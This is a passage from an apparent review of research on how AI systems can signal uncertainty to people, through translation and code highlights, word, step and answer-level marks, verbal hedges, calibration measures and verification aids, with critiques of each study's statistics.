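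*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by members of the same team, examines how this problem affects detectors. They found that trained detectors have trouble when annotators disagree about what counts as an error, and that testing against a single annotator gives brittle results. A detector can therefore look bad because it disagrees with one annotator.

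Better detection would not have solved everything, either. The uncertainty method highlighted all 13 planted errors in both languages, but the translators still left 40% of them in the text. In the formula from the first section, flag recall r was 1 and a was only 0.6. The translators had seen many highlights on acceptable words, and a highlight shows where to look but not what is wrong. Someone who glances at a highlighted acronym and doesn't know the correct one may well leave it unchanged.

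Professional translators also have less to gain from being told where to look, because they already read every sentence against the source as part of their job. The blue list in the Accenture experiment, by contrast, saved people a comparison they might otherwise have skipped.

Finally, the groups may be too small to show a difference. With three translators per condition and language, one careful or careless person can hide a real benefit of good highlights or create a false one. The near-ideal highlights may well have caused the excellent Italian result, but finding out would take a larger study.

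### What other studies add

The QE4PE results seem to conflict with an earlier experiment in which better highlights helped a lot. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) asked 16 professional translators and one student to correct German machine translations of 32 English Wikipedia sentences. Words appeared in green if they were probably right and in red if they were probably wrong. A real detector with an F1 score of 63.5% coloured some of the sentences. For the others, the team simulated detectors with scores of 75%, 85% and 95% by flipping some of the correct labels.

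On a nine-point scale of helpfulness, the real detector averaged 1.5, and the simulated ones averaged 3.25, 7 and 8. Translators also worked faster with the better highlights, and their translations came closer to a reference version. Shenoy and colleagues concluded that highlights need an F1 score of at least 80% to be useful. They didn't test 80%, which is just the midpoint between a level that people disliked and one they liked.

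Everyone in the experiment worked with highlights, so it shows that good highlights are better than bad ones, but not that they are better than none. QE4PE did compare highlights with no highlights, and its results were much less encouraging. Shenoy and colleagues' quality measure also favours accurate highlights, because it scores a translation by its closeness to a reference translation. The correct labels depend on that same reference, so highlights based on them steer the translator towards it. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge this and call for human judges.

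The simulated scores are uncertain too. The team flipped labels more often for the kinds of word that real detectors get wrong, using

P(flip) = P(error) × F1 of the real detector / target F1

The real detector mislabelled 48% of nouns, so with a target of 100% this formula would still flip about 30% of noun labels, when it should flip none. Unless the team corrected for this in some other way, the "95%" highlights were much less accurate than that. The statistics are also hard to check, because the paper gives the same t value, 1.746, for all four levels of helpfulness. That is the cut-off for significance in a one-sided test with 17 people, so it is probably not the result of any of the four tests.

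Other researchers have rated whole sentences instead of words. Sentence ratings are easier to predict, and they can guide the decision whether to fix a sentence or translate it from scratch. *Questing for quality estimation a user study* (Parra Escartín, Béchara and Orăsan, 2017) used a traffic light for that decision, and Shenoy and colleagues summarise its results as showing that accurate ratings can cut time and effort significantly. In a 2015 study by Turchi and colleagues, coloured sentence labels sped up the work, but only for sentences of 5 to 20 words that needed more than minimal correction. Teixeira and O'Brien (2017) showed 20 professionals a percentage for each sentence and found that this was not enough to help them.

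The newer evidence on sentence scores is also mixed. *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (2025) reports that the scores significantly reduced the time student translators needed to correct English-to-Chinese translations, with no clear difference between more and less experienced students. But students may need more guidance than professionals, and a shorter editing time is an improvement only if the translations are no worse.

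In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation* (2026), post-editors saw several machine translations of the same text, each with a quality score, and chose one to correct. They often ignored the scores and chose translations by large language models that the scoring software had ranked lower. They seem to have been right, because the software ranked NLLB, the model from QE4PE, second, but NLLB's performance was middling to weak. The scores were more useful for finding errors in mediocre translations than for distinguishing between good ones. This is a problem for highlights, because as translation models improve, more of the work will consist of finding rare errors in good text.

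Sarti and colleagues suggest combining highlights with proposed corrections, so that translators can see why a word is highlighted. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) describes such a tool. Its user study asked participants about their workload and compared the tool with the traditional method, marking errors by hand in a spreadsheet, so it can't show whether suggestions add anything to highlights alone. A model can also suggest a wrong correction that reads well. *CHORUS* (2026), which describes another tool for professional translators, warns of such invented edits and notes that it is still unclear how error annotations should guide revision. Testing whether suggestions help would require giving some translators highlights alone and others highlights with suggestions, and including errors for which the suggestion is wrong.

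## Highlighting uncertain words, phrases and reasoning steps

Raw word probabilities were the worst predictor of which words people would change among the signals that Sarti and colleagues tried for their translation highlights. An experiment with programmers had pointed to the same weakness two years earlier, when it found that highlights were useful on words people were likely to edit but not on improbable words. Later experiments looked at how much text a mark should cover: a word, a phrase, a reasoning step or a whole answer.

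### Improbable words and wrong content

When a model gives the token it chose a low probability, other tokens were also plausible, but they may have meant the same thing. Suppose someone asks for a function that counts the people aged 18 or over, and the model writes:

```python
def count_adults(ages):
    total = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age > 18:
            total += 1
    return total
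```

The function leaves out everyone who is exactly 18, because the fourth line needs `>=` instead of `>`. The model could just as well have called its counter `count`, `n` or `adults`, so it might give `total` a probability of only 0.3 when the name first appears, but give the faulty `>` a probability of 0.8. A tool that highlights every token below 0.7 would then mark `total`, which is harmless, but not the bug.

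An error can also make the words after it more probable. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed people an AI answer that wrongly states that US regulators have approved the drug spironolactone for acne. The answer later mentions "this approval" and "this regulatory endorsement". A model can give these phrases high probabilities because they follow naturally from the false first sentence, even though they repeat its mistake.

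Low probability is a better warning of error when only one answer can be right. If a model gives similar probabilities to two figures for a car's cargo space, at least one of them is wrong, whereas two names for a counter variable can both be fine. That may be why red marks on improbable measurements helped people choose the right car in the experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues.

Bo and colleagues used the same signal on logical arguments, with less success. They marked words pink if the probability was below about 61% and red if it was below about 37%, then manually removed some highlights from words like "the". Of the three kinds of friction they tested, only highlighting significantly lowered all three ratings of the advice: how accurate it seemed, how helpful it was and how confident it made people. On the logic questions, people who saw highlights also gained more confidence when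 they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right.

### Two kinds of highlight for programmers

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large US technology company to correct three short Python programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Each programmer had ten minutes per program and corrected one without highlights, one with improbable tokens highlighted and one with likely edits highlighted.

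To find the likely edits, the team had asked other programmers to correct the same three programs, six people per program. The team highlighted every token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of code, 203 and 205 characters in total.

One of the programs was meant to convert numbers to base 7, but it added a stray "0" to every result. The likely-edit method highlighted only that "0". The probability method highlighted `class`, `if`, `else` and `return`, which were all correct. A model often has several reasonable ways to start a new block of code, so words like these can have low probabilities.

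The averages across the three programs were:

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (limit 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Programmers who reached the limit | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Tests that the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1 to 7) | (none) | 2.9 | 3.9 |

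Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with improbable tokens highlighted. They were also faster than programmers without highlights, but that difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.066). The 10-minute limit probably hid part of it, since anyone who needed longer was counted as taking 10 minutes. The difference in tests passed looks large but could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Highlighting improbable tokens had no clear benefit on any measure.

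Colour alone didn't make people change the code. They changed 65% of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, compared with 47% of the same tokens without highlighting. They changed 26% of improbable tokens with highlighting and 23% without it. The Italian translators in QE4PE, by contrast, edited highlighted text about twice as often as people who saw the same text without highlights.

Vasconcelos and colleagues report that programmers kept 87.1% of the tokens that the likely-edit method left unhighlighted, but only 79.3% of all tokens in programs without highlights. This difference isn't good evidence that programmers neglected unhighlighted code, because the 79.3% includes the tokens most in need of editing.

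The published averages allow a fairer one. With likely edits highlighted, programmers kept 75.3% of all tokens, including 35.3% of the highlighted ones. If h is the share of tokens with a highlight, then

0.753 = 0.353h + 0.871(1 − h)

which makes h about 0.23. In programs without highlights, programmers kept 53.5% of those same tokens. If s is the share they kept of the other tokens, then

0.793 = 0.535 × 0.23 + 0.77s

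and s is about 0.87. Programmers therefore kept about 87% of the other tokens with or without highlights. The calculation is rough because the mix of programs varied slightly between conditions, but it gives no sign that highlights made programmers edit the rest less.

Programmers can edit code without finding all its errors, as the base 7 program shows. Deleting the "0" was enough to pass the supplied tests, but the code still lacked a line to handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers with the likely-edit highlight submitted this incomplete version, as did three of ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of eleven without highlights. Those with the likely-edit highlight submitted it after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 minutes for those without highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlight caused the mistake.

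Even the likely-edit highlights got only a neutral rating for usefulness. Some programmers complained that a highlight doesn't show whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the line. Others ignored the highlights on improbable tokens because there were so many.

The team had also made the likely-edit highlights under ideal conditions, using corrections to the same programs. A real tool has to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected yet.

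### Predicting which code needs repair

In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) tested how well software can make that prediction. They had two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-Coder, write functions for well over a thousand programming problems. When a function failed its tests, they used stronger models to search for the smallest repair that would pass. They counted the tokens changed by the repair as wrong.

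These labels have two advantages over programmers' edits. A tool trained on edits never learns about the bugs that programmers overlook, but the tests catch at least some of them. Gros and Devanbu also counted a token as wrong if the repair inserted something directly before it, so a detector trained on these labels could learn to mark where code is missing, which ordinary highlights can't do.

They compared four sources of confidence. The table gives the chance that a random correct token gets a higher confidence than a random token in need of repair, so guessing would score 0.5:

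| Source of confidence | Code by GPT-4o | Code by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Comparison with other versions of the code | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Confidence the model states for each line | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Trained detector | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The trained detector, a small classifier that reads a Qwen model's internal activations as the model processes the code, did best. Token probability was barely better than guessing on Qwen's code. This supports the finding by Vasconcelos and colleagues, using far more programs than the three in their study.

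But the detector's advantage mostly disappeared on unfamiliar code. Detectors trained on short programming exercises scored only between 0.54 and 0.60 on functions from GitHub projects. A company that wants such a detector would probably need to train it on code like its own. Both code models are also old now, and newer ones may make mistakes that are harder to detect.

The detectors did slightly better when they rated whole lines (0.78 and 0.83) instead of single tokens. Some programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues also asked for marks on lines or blocks, because they found many small highlights distracting. Larger marks may therefore be more accurate and easier to read.

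### Colouring words or whole phrases

*Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) compared two sizes of mark in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an AI answer with errors, and a source text they were to treat as true. The first experiment used a question about Beyoncé's films, and roughly half of the answer was wrong. The second used either a medical or a human resources question.

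Each piece of the answer had a factuality score from 0 to 1 for how well it matched the source. There were three ways of showing the scores:

- colour every piece on a scale from red to green
- colour only the pieces that score below 0.5
- print the score next to every piece, with a coloured underline

The researchers applied each of these to single terms (mostly words) and to phrases, which made six designs. In the phrase versions, one wrong word lowered the score of the whole phrase.

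Everyone rated the plain answer first and then the six designs. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the plain answer and three of the designs:

| Design | Trust, first experiment | Trust, second | Ease of checking, first | Ease of checking, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.6 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.3 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Every term coloured | 3.6 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
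| Score next to every term | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Participants liked coloured phrases best in both experiments. Do and colleagues also conclude that this design makes an answer easier to check, but the improvement was significant only in the first experiment. In the second, people found the answer significantly harder to check when every term had a colour or a score. Do and colleagues suspect there was too much to look at. The first answer had 10 marked terms, while the medical answer had 17 and the human resources answer had 39.

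The study can't show whether any design helps people find errors, because participants didn't have to find any. They rated how easy checking seemed, and a display can feel helpful without changing which errors people catch. The scores behind the highlighting were also better than a real tool's would be. The researchers wrote the first set by hand and produced the second by comparing the faulty answer with a correct version of it, which a working tool wouldn't have.

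People trusted the AI more after the colours showed them how much of its answer was wrong, which Do and colleagues see as a sign of better-calibrated trust. Most participants had already rated the plain answer as inaccurate, and their trust rose when they saw that the scores identified the errors. The few who had rated the plain answer as accurate lost trust.

That is plausible, but there were only 17 such people in the first experiment and 13 in the second. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because people who give an unusually high or low rating the first time tend to give a more ordinary one the second time, whatever happens in between. A control group that rated the plain answer twice would have shown how much of the change came from regression to the mean.

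The rise in trust could still be reasonable, because the question was about "the AI system", not the answer. A system that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that presents the same errors without comment. The rise also doesn't necessarily contradict Li and Aral, whose highlights lowered trust in search answers, because most of the IBM employees already knew the answer was bad, while the colours may have been the first hint of a problem for many of Li and Aral's participants.

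### Marks per word, per reasoning step or per answer

Villavicencio and colleagues measured whether people reached the right answer. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, mostly had university degrees and didn't work in medicine. Each answered eight yes/no questions about medicines and illnesses with help from answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four of which were right and four wrong. Participants could follow links to sources or search the web before deciding.

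The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four versions. One group saw plain answers, and the other three saw uncertainty in different forms:

- Per word: a darker red background meant a lower probability for that word, and a slider set how uncertain a word had to be to get a highlight.
- Per reasoning step: a diagram connected the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with an uncertainty percentage that came from the model's own estimates.
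- Per answer: a bar under the text showed a single percentage, also stated by the model.

The results were:

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 55.7% | 34.2% | 4.25 |
| Per word | 73.0% | 64.8% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.16 |
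| Per step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 31.8% | 24.7% | 3.96 |
| Per answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | No significant change | No significant change | 4.09 |

Word marks significantly raised agreement with the AI. Step marks significantly reduced link clicks and web searches. Step marks and answer marks each significantly lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the marks improved accuracy, but a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, because the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly seven points either way with groups of this size.

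More agreement would be good news if people had mainly accepted more of the right answers. The paper's text and its table disagree on some of the separate figures for right and wrong answers, but the overall averages are enough to work them out. People are correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one. Let A be the share of cases in which they agreed with the AI and C the share in which they were correct. Since half of the AI's answers were wrong,

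agreement with right answers = A + C − 0.5

agreement with wrong answers = A − C + 0.5

Without marks, people accepted about 83% of the right answers and 52% of the wrong ones. With word marks, they accepted about 88% and 58%. The marks seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, and the gain on right answers and the loss on wrong ones cancelled out.

The benefit of people accepting more correct answers and the harm of them accepting more errors cancelled out only because half of the AI's answers were wrong. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten and people had behaved the same way, word marks would have raised accuracy from about 80% to 83%, even though people would have accepted more of the errors. Word marks could therefore look useful in an experiment with a very reliable AI even when they have made people worse at rejecting mistakes.

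Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that when a few words are marked in red, readers may feel reassured about the rest and take them as settled. *SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a detector for doubtful passages, also warns that readers "may reasonably infer that the unhighlighted remainder has been checked". The experiment didn't ask participants what they made of unmarked words, so this remains a guess. Some participants used the marks to decide what to verify, while others called them "visual noise".

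It is harder to explain why accuracy did not improve. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that the questions were difficult and that models are often overconfident. Difficulty probably played a part. One participant reported checking carefully and being very confident, yet got only half of the questions right.

Overconfidence doesn't fit the answer-level scores well, though. The model's uncertainty scores were 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for its four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the right ones. Someone who rejected every answer with a score above 50% would have got at least five of the eight questions right, or 62.5%. The people who saw these scores averaged 61.7%, even though they could also check the links and search the web.

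Perhaps the participants didn't know how to use the percentages. On a yes/no question, an uncertainty of 87% should mean that the opposite answer is probably right. But a reader may take it only as advice to look up the answer, and then find nothing that settles the question. Several participants also said they didn't understand where the percentages came from. A label such as "this answer is probably wrong" might have worked better, but eight questions are too few to show that the scores are reliable enough to justify it.

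### What the comparison of sizes can show

The paper attributes its results to granularity, or how much of the output each mark covers. But the three versions also differed in what they measured and how they displayed it. The word marks used probabilities and shades of red, the step marks used stated uncertainty and a diagram, and the answer marks used stated uncertainty and a bar. If the word marks had used stated uncertainty, or the diagram had been a list, the results might have been different.

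Villavicencio and colleagues defend this choice by saying that, in practice, each size needs its own method and display. That isn't quite true, because they note in their own review of earlier work that software can show token probabilities for single words, or combine them for each reasoning step or for the whole answer. Three versions made this way, all with the same shades of red, would have isolated the effect of size.

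Random assignment still supports conclusions about each complete design. This word display made people agree with the AI more often, and this diagram made them check outside sources less, so more detailed marks don't automatically make people more careful. The results don't show that marks on words are worse than marks on steps, or that either effect would appear with a better measure of uncertainty.

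The drop in link clicks can also be interpreted in more than one way. Villavicencio and colleagues think that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking sources. If so, this did little harm here, since their accuracy was only about one point below that of people without marks. But the links may not have been very useful, as participants complained that some were broken or irrelevant. Clicking less could do more harm when the sources are good.

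Any fixed size for highlights may be the wrong choice. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to highlight whatever they doubted in long AI answers. The participants highlighted single words, sentences and whole passages, but some doubts concerned how two statements fit together. One reader asked why an answer said something had been observed in 1054 but "first detected in 1968". Either date could be right by itself, so a score for each word can't express that doubt.

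Mei and colleagues then built a tool that marks doubtful content of different sizes, puts the most important items first, and adds context and possible responses to each. This addresses the programmers' complaint that a highlight doesn't show what to do next. In a test with 18 people, checking was more efficient and less demanding with the tool than with confidence marks alone. However, the test had no version without marks. The tool also changed several things at once, so the benefit may have come from the explanations or the ordering rather than the size of the marks.

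## Confidence stated in words and explanations offered with answers

A model can mark an answer as doubtful in the text itself, with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Unlike colours and percentages, the phrase doesn't need an interface that can display it, and it remains when someone pastes the answer into an email. The model can also add reasons or evidence, which might help a reader decide what to do about the doubt.

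### What people read into a default answer

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so readers have to judge an answer by its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025, measured how well readers do this. Steyvers described "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" (UC Irvine, 2025).

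The 301 participants, all native English speakers in the United States, each saw 40 questions with AI answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most answers came with an explanation. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam-style multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

Participants never saw the model's own confidence, which the researchers took from its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability of the letter the model chose. For trivia, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true".

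The team scored people and models on two measures. The first, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here band m contains nₘ of the N answers. Because the formula uses absolute differences, overconfidence in one band can't cancel out underconfidence in another. The second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence assigned at random scores 0.5.

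| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched phrases | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Right ranked above wrong: model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Right ranked above wrong: people, default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
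| Right ranked above wrong: people, matched phrases | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated the two fairly well. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues report this for all three models, but the effect was much smaller on trivia, where people's calibration error was hardly worse than the model's.

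The choice of questions probably exaggerates how much people overestimate accuracy. The team picked questions so that low model confidence came up about as often as high confidence, which made the sets unusually hard. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who knew the model's usual accuracy and expected 85% would have seemed to overestimate it by 22 points. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is more worrying for reviewers.

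### Longer explanations and matched phrases

For 179 of the participants, the team told the models to say they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each phrase came with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence fell with each step down from "sure" to "not sure".

People were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with only the confidence phrase. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the phrase alone. Both scores are close to chance, probably because the team had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's actual confidence.

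To estimate the effect of phrases that reflect the model's confidence, the team later selected only the responses where the phrase happened to match it. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above that. The "matched phrases" rows in the table use only these responses. People's judgements improved on both measures for all three models, and a further experiment with 81 people and differently worded explanations had similar results.

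The improvement partly comes from the cut-offs, which the team chose because they gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs the team tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 and the ranking score was 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remained. Participants also never used a system whose phrases consistently matched its confidence. With such a system, people might learn to rely on the phrases more, or stop noticing them.

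Asking a model to sound unsure can also make its answer worse. On one question, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the prompt asked for a very short explanation of why it was not sure, the model gave a weak reason and ended by naming a different, wrong option. A tool that adds phrases of uncertainty should therefore leave the rest of the explanation unchanged.

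Matched phrases did not make people's own answers more accurate. In the multiple-choice part, participants also answered each question, and they chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5 they got 51% right, compared with the model's 52%. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to correct it. When they chose a different answer from the AI's, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions.

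### "I'm not sure, but..."

A warning is more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) let 404 online workers use any resources they liked to answer eight yes/no medical questions. The AI answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and half were wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues later used a similar study design for their uncertainty displays.

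The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group had no AI, and another saw plain AI answers. In the other two, half of the AI answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The researchers placed the hedges at random, so right and wrong answers were equally likely to have one.

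| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Said they searched the web | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Minutes per question | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 | 1.57 |

First-person hedges ("I'm not sure") raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges ("it's not clear") raised it by four, which was not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the exact wording matters, but their direct comparison of the two wordings found no significant difference in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person hedges work better.

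An exploratory breakdown suggests that the two wordings worked differently. It gives the share of questions that people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether its answer had a hedge:

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group without hedges | 88.5% | (none) | 33.0% | (none) |
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
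| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Impersonal hedges had the larger effect on the answers that included them. They helped people reject wrong answers, but also made them reject more right ones. On wrong answers without a hedge, people shown impersonal hedges elsewhere did no better than people who never saw a hedge.

The first-person group did better even on wrong answers without a hedge, rejecting 44% of them compared with 33%. Reading "I'm not sure" may have made people warier of the whole system. That would fit with their being less willing to use it again (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges and 3.4 with impersonal ones). If so, a first-person hedge can also help people reject unmarked errors. But the researchers didn't test the difference in rejection rates for significance, and one group may simply have been more careful.

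A tool in practical use would be designed to hedge only wrong answers. If people reacted to each kind of answer as they did here, hedging every wrong answer and no correct ones would give an accuracy of about 72% with first-person wording and 71% with impersonal wording, compared with 61% without hedges, calculated the same way. The wording of the hedges would then matter much less than their placement.

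People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest, because nearly all of them searched the web and the AI misled the others half the time. They got 77.9% right on the questions the AI answered correctly and 64.7% on the rest. By these figures, people with plain AI answers would do better than people without AI once the AI was right more than about 75% of the time. Today's systems may well be above that level on such questions.

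Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 took them to mean that the AI couldn't answer that question properly. A few thought the AI was avoiding liability or adding a standard medical caveat. More people would probably think this if a tool hedged nearly everything.

### Whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated

Steyvers and colleagues matched phrases to token probabilities, and Kim and colleagues placed hedges at random. In an ordinary chatbot, the model generates the phrase itself, so the phrase is useful only if the confidence it expresses tracks the model's accuracy.

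The measurements so far don't justify assuming that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The small Llama model that Hobelsberger and colleagues tested in 2025 was badly overconfident. In 2026, GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident when answering questions but not when recognising AI-generated portraits.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models have better information about their own accuracy than they express. The researchers asked a model questions without mentioning confidence and recorded its internal activations. They then trained a linear predictor to estimate from those activations how often the model would answer each question correctly over repeated attempts. The predictor's estimates were well calibrated.

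The model's stated confidence was also readable from the activations, but along a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that tracks accuracy, so the two signals are largely unrelated. Pushing the activations along the direction for stated confidence raised or lowered the number the model gave, and adjusting the push for each question improved calibration. This could provide the matched phrases that Steyvers and colleagues only simulated, but it requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

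Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses about why models sound too sure. The first is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer detailed, convincing explanations. The second is that a model commits to an answer before explaining it, so the most probable explanation is one that supports the answer. If the second guess is right, an explanation is especially poor evidence that the answer is correct, since a wrong answer would get a supportive explanation too.

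Developers' published rules now require models to be honest about uncertainty. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganised its description of desired model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which covers what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Honesty about what a model does should also rule out presenting half-finished work as complete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new texts similar in practice, but complained that many new examples have obvious answers and teach little about hard cases. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a document of this kind, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) concedes that outputs "might not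 always adhere to the constitution's ideals". In March, before the reorganisation, Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) introduced OpenAI's test suite for how well its models follow the Spec. Reviewers still can't tell from a general rule about honesty whether "fairly sure" means 60% or 90%, so a firm that relies on such phrases should compare them with the model's accuracy on the firm's own work.

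### Full text, retrieved passages or an AI explanation

A reviewer who doubts an answer needs something to check it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, compared three aids for this. An AI had extracted five details, such as the study's location and main finding, from each of three articles about threatened animals. The articles and instructions were written for the public, so the 162 US participants didn't need scientific training.

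About 30% of the answers people saw were wrong. The team had created these by asking the model for plausible but incorrect ones. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere cut the share of capercaillie nests they raided from 53% to 22%, but the wrong answer gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

Each group had one aid. The first group could open and search the full article. The second group saw the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer and its field name. The third group saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

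Irons and colleagues report how often people accepted an answer (A) and how often they judged it correctly (C). If r is the share of right answers that people accepted and w is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

A = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

C = 0.7r + 0.3w

Solving for r and w gives the last two columns of this table. They are approximate because the 30% is an average.

| Aid | Time per correct judgement | Judged correctly | Accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
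|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 74% |
| Three passages | 33 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 40% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and people felt equally confident with all three aids. But people with AI explanations accepted almost every answer and caught only about 40% of the wrong ones. In a separate test on the wrong answers, they did significantly worse than the other groups. They also rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article.

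The explanations were biased, however, because the team prompted the model to justify the answer even when it was wrong. The team also told participants that the explanation was a check by a different AI. The model sometimes generated objections to a wrong answer anyway, and the team kept them. Explanations from a model prompted to look for errors might do much better. The result is still a reason to be wary of asking a chatbot why its answer is right, because that question also prompts it to defend the answer.

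Irons and colleagues attribute the difference to what each aid automates. Retrieved passages save people the search but leave the judgement to them. An AI explanation also recommends a verdict, so people may stop thinking about the content.

The best aid depended on the type of answer. For simple details, such as a location or the technology used, people were about equally accurate with the full article, passages or AI explanations, so passages and explanations saved time without clearly reducing accuracy. For lists and summaries, such as the threats to an animal or the main finding, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with AI explanations. Accuracy with passages fell in between, and the difference from the full article could be due to chance.

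Passages made people too suspicious of these longer answers. A correct summary may draw on more than three paragraphs, and people seem to have rejected what they couldn't fully confirm. Rejecting a correct answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but it wastes time if someone then redoes the work. It seems sensible to show passages for single facts and to open the full source for answers that combine several parts of it. The split between simple and complex answers was exploratory, though, and professionals checking real scientific papers may behave differently.

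The team also excluded responses to articles when people had hardly opened their aid. The figures therefore describe people who used their aid, while many users of a real tool might never click on it. The study does not test omissions, since the wrong answers contained false content. Three passages chosen to match an answer are unlikely to reveal what it left out, because the search looks for words already in the answer.

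SCILIRE, a data-extraction system from the same agency, combines several aids. It marks how closely each answer matches the source text, retrieves three passages and writes an explanation if asked (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026, *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets*). Irons and colleagues also suggest explanations that argue both for and against an answer. In earlier fact-checking experiments, such explanations reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it. Nobody has yet compared these combinations of aids with passages alone.

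### Highlighted evidence

Highlighting the evidence inside an answer can have the same effect as a one-sided explanation. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models highlight key facts in a question and use the same colours for those facts in the answer, so that readers could trace each one. This also made the models more accurate on most of the tasks in the study.

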